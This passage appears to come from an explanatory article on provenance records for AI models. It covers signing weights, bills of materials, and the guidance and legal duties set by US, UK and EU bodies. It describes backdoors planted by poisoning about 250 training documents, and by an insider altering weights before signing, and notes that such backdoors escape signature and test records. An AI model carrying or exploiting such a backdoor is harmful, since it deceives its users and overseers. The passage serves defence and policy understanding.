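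The attacker may not need many documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result may not hold for more complicated behavior. But a bill of materials that lists a dataset of hundreds of millions of documents would not show that 250 of them were poisoned.

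An employee could also plant a backdoor in the weights before the signing program computes their digests, and the signature would then cover the altered files.

OMS may eventually let publishers include test results in what they sign. A signed result would show who reported a score and for exactly which files, but not whether the testers had tried the trigger phrase.

Provenance records are more useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find that a dataset contained hostile documents, a company with good records can look up every model trained on it, including fine-tuned and converted copies. Without records, the company would have to ask each supplier, and some suppliers would not know.

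### Official guidance and legal duties

Governments have begun to ask for some of these records, mostly in non-binding guidance. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries recommended using digital signatures and checksums to confirm where an AI system's parts came from and that nobody had altered them. The UK's voluntary code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, asks developers to release digests for the model components they share.

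Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation about how they trained and tested them, and to publish a summary of the training data. The Act does not require them to sign the weights. It exempts most open-weight models under free licences from the detailed documentation, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Publishers of exempt models must still release the training data summary.

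People who modify a model may take on duties of their own. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these duties generally apply when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of software and connected devices to keep a bill of materials covering at least the main components. Its main duties apply from December 2027 and could lead companies to ask their model suppliers for better records. However, the Act does not require makers to publish the list, and it excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially. A volunteer who converts a model to GGUF and gives it away will therefore probably have no duty under either law to record where it came from.
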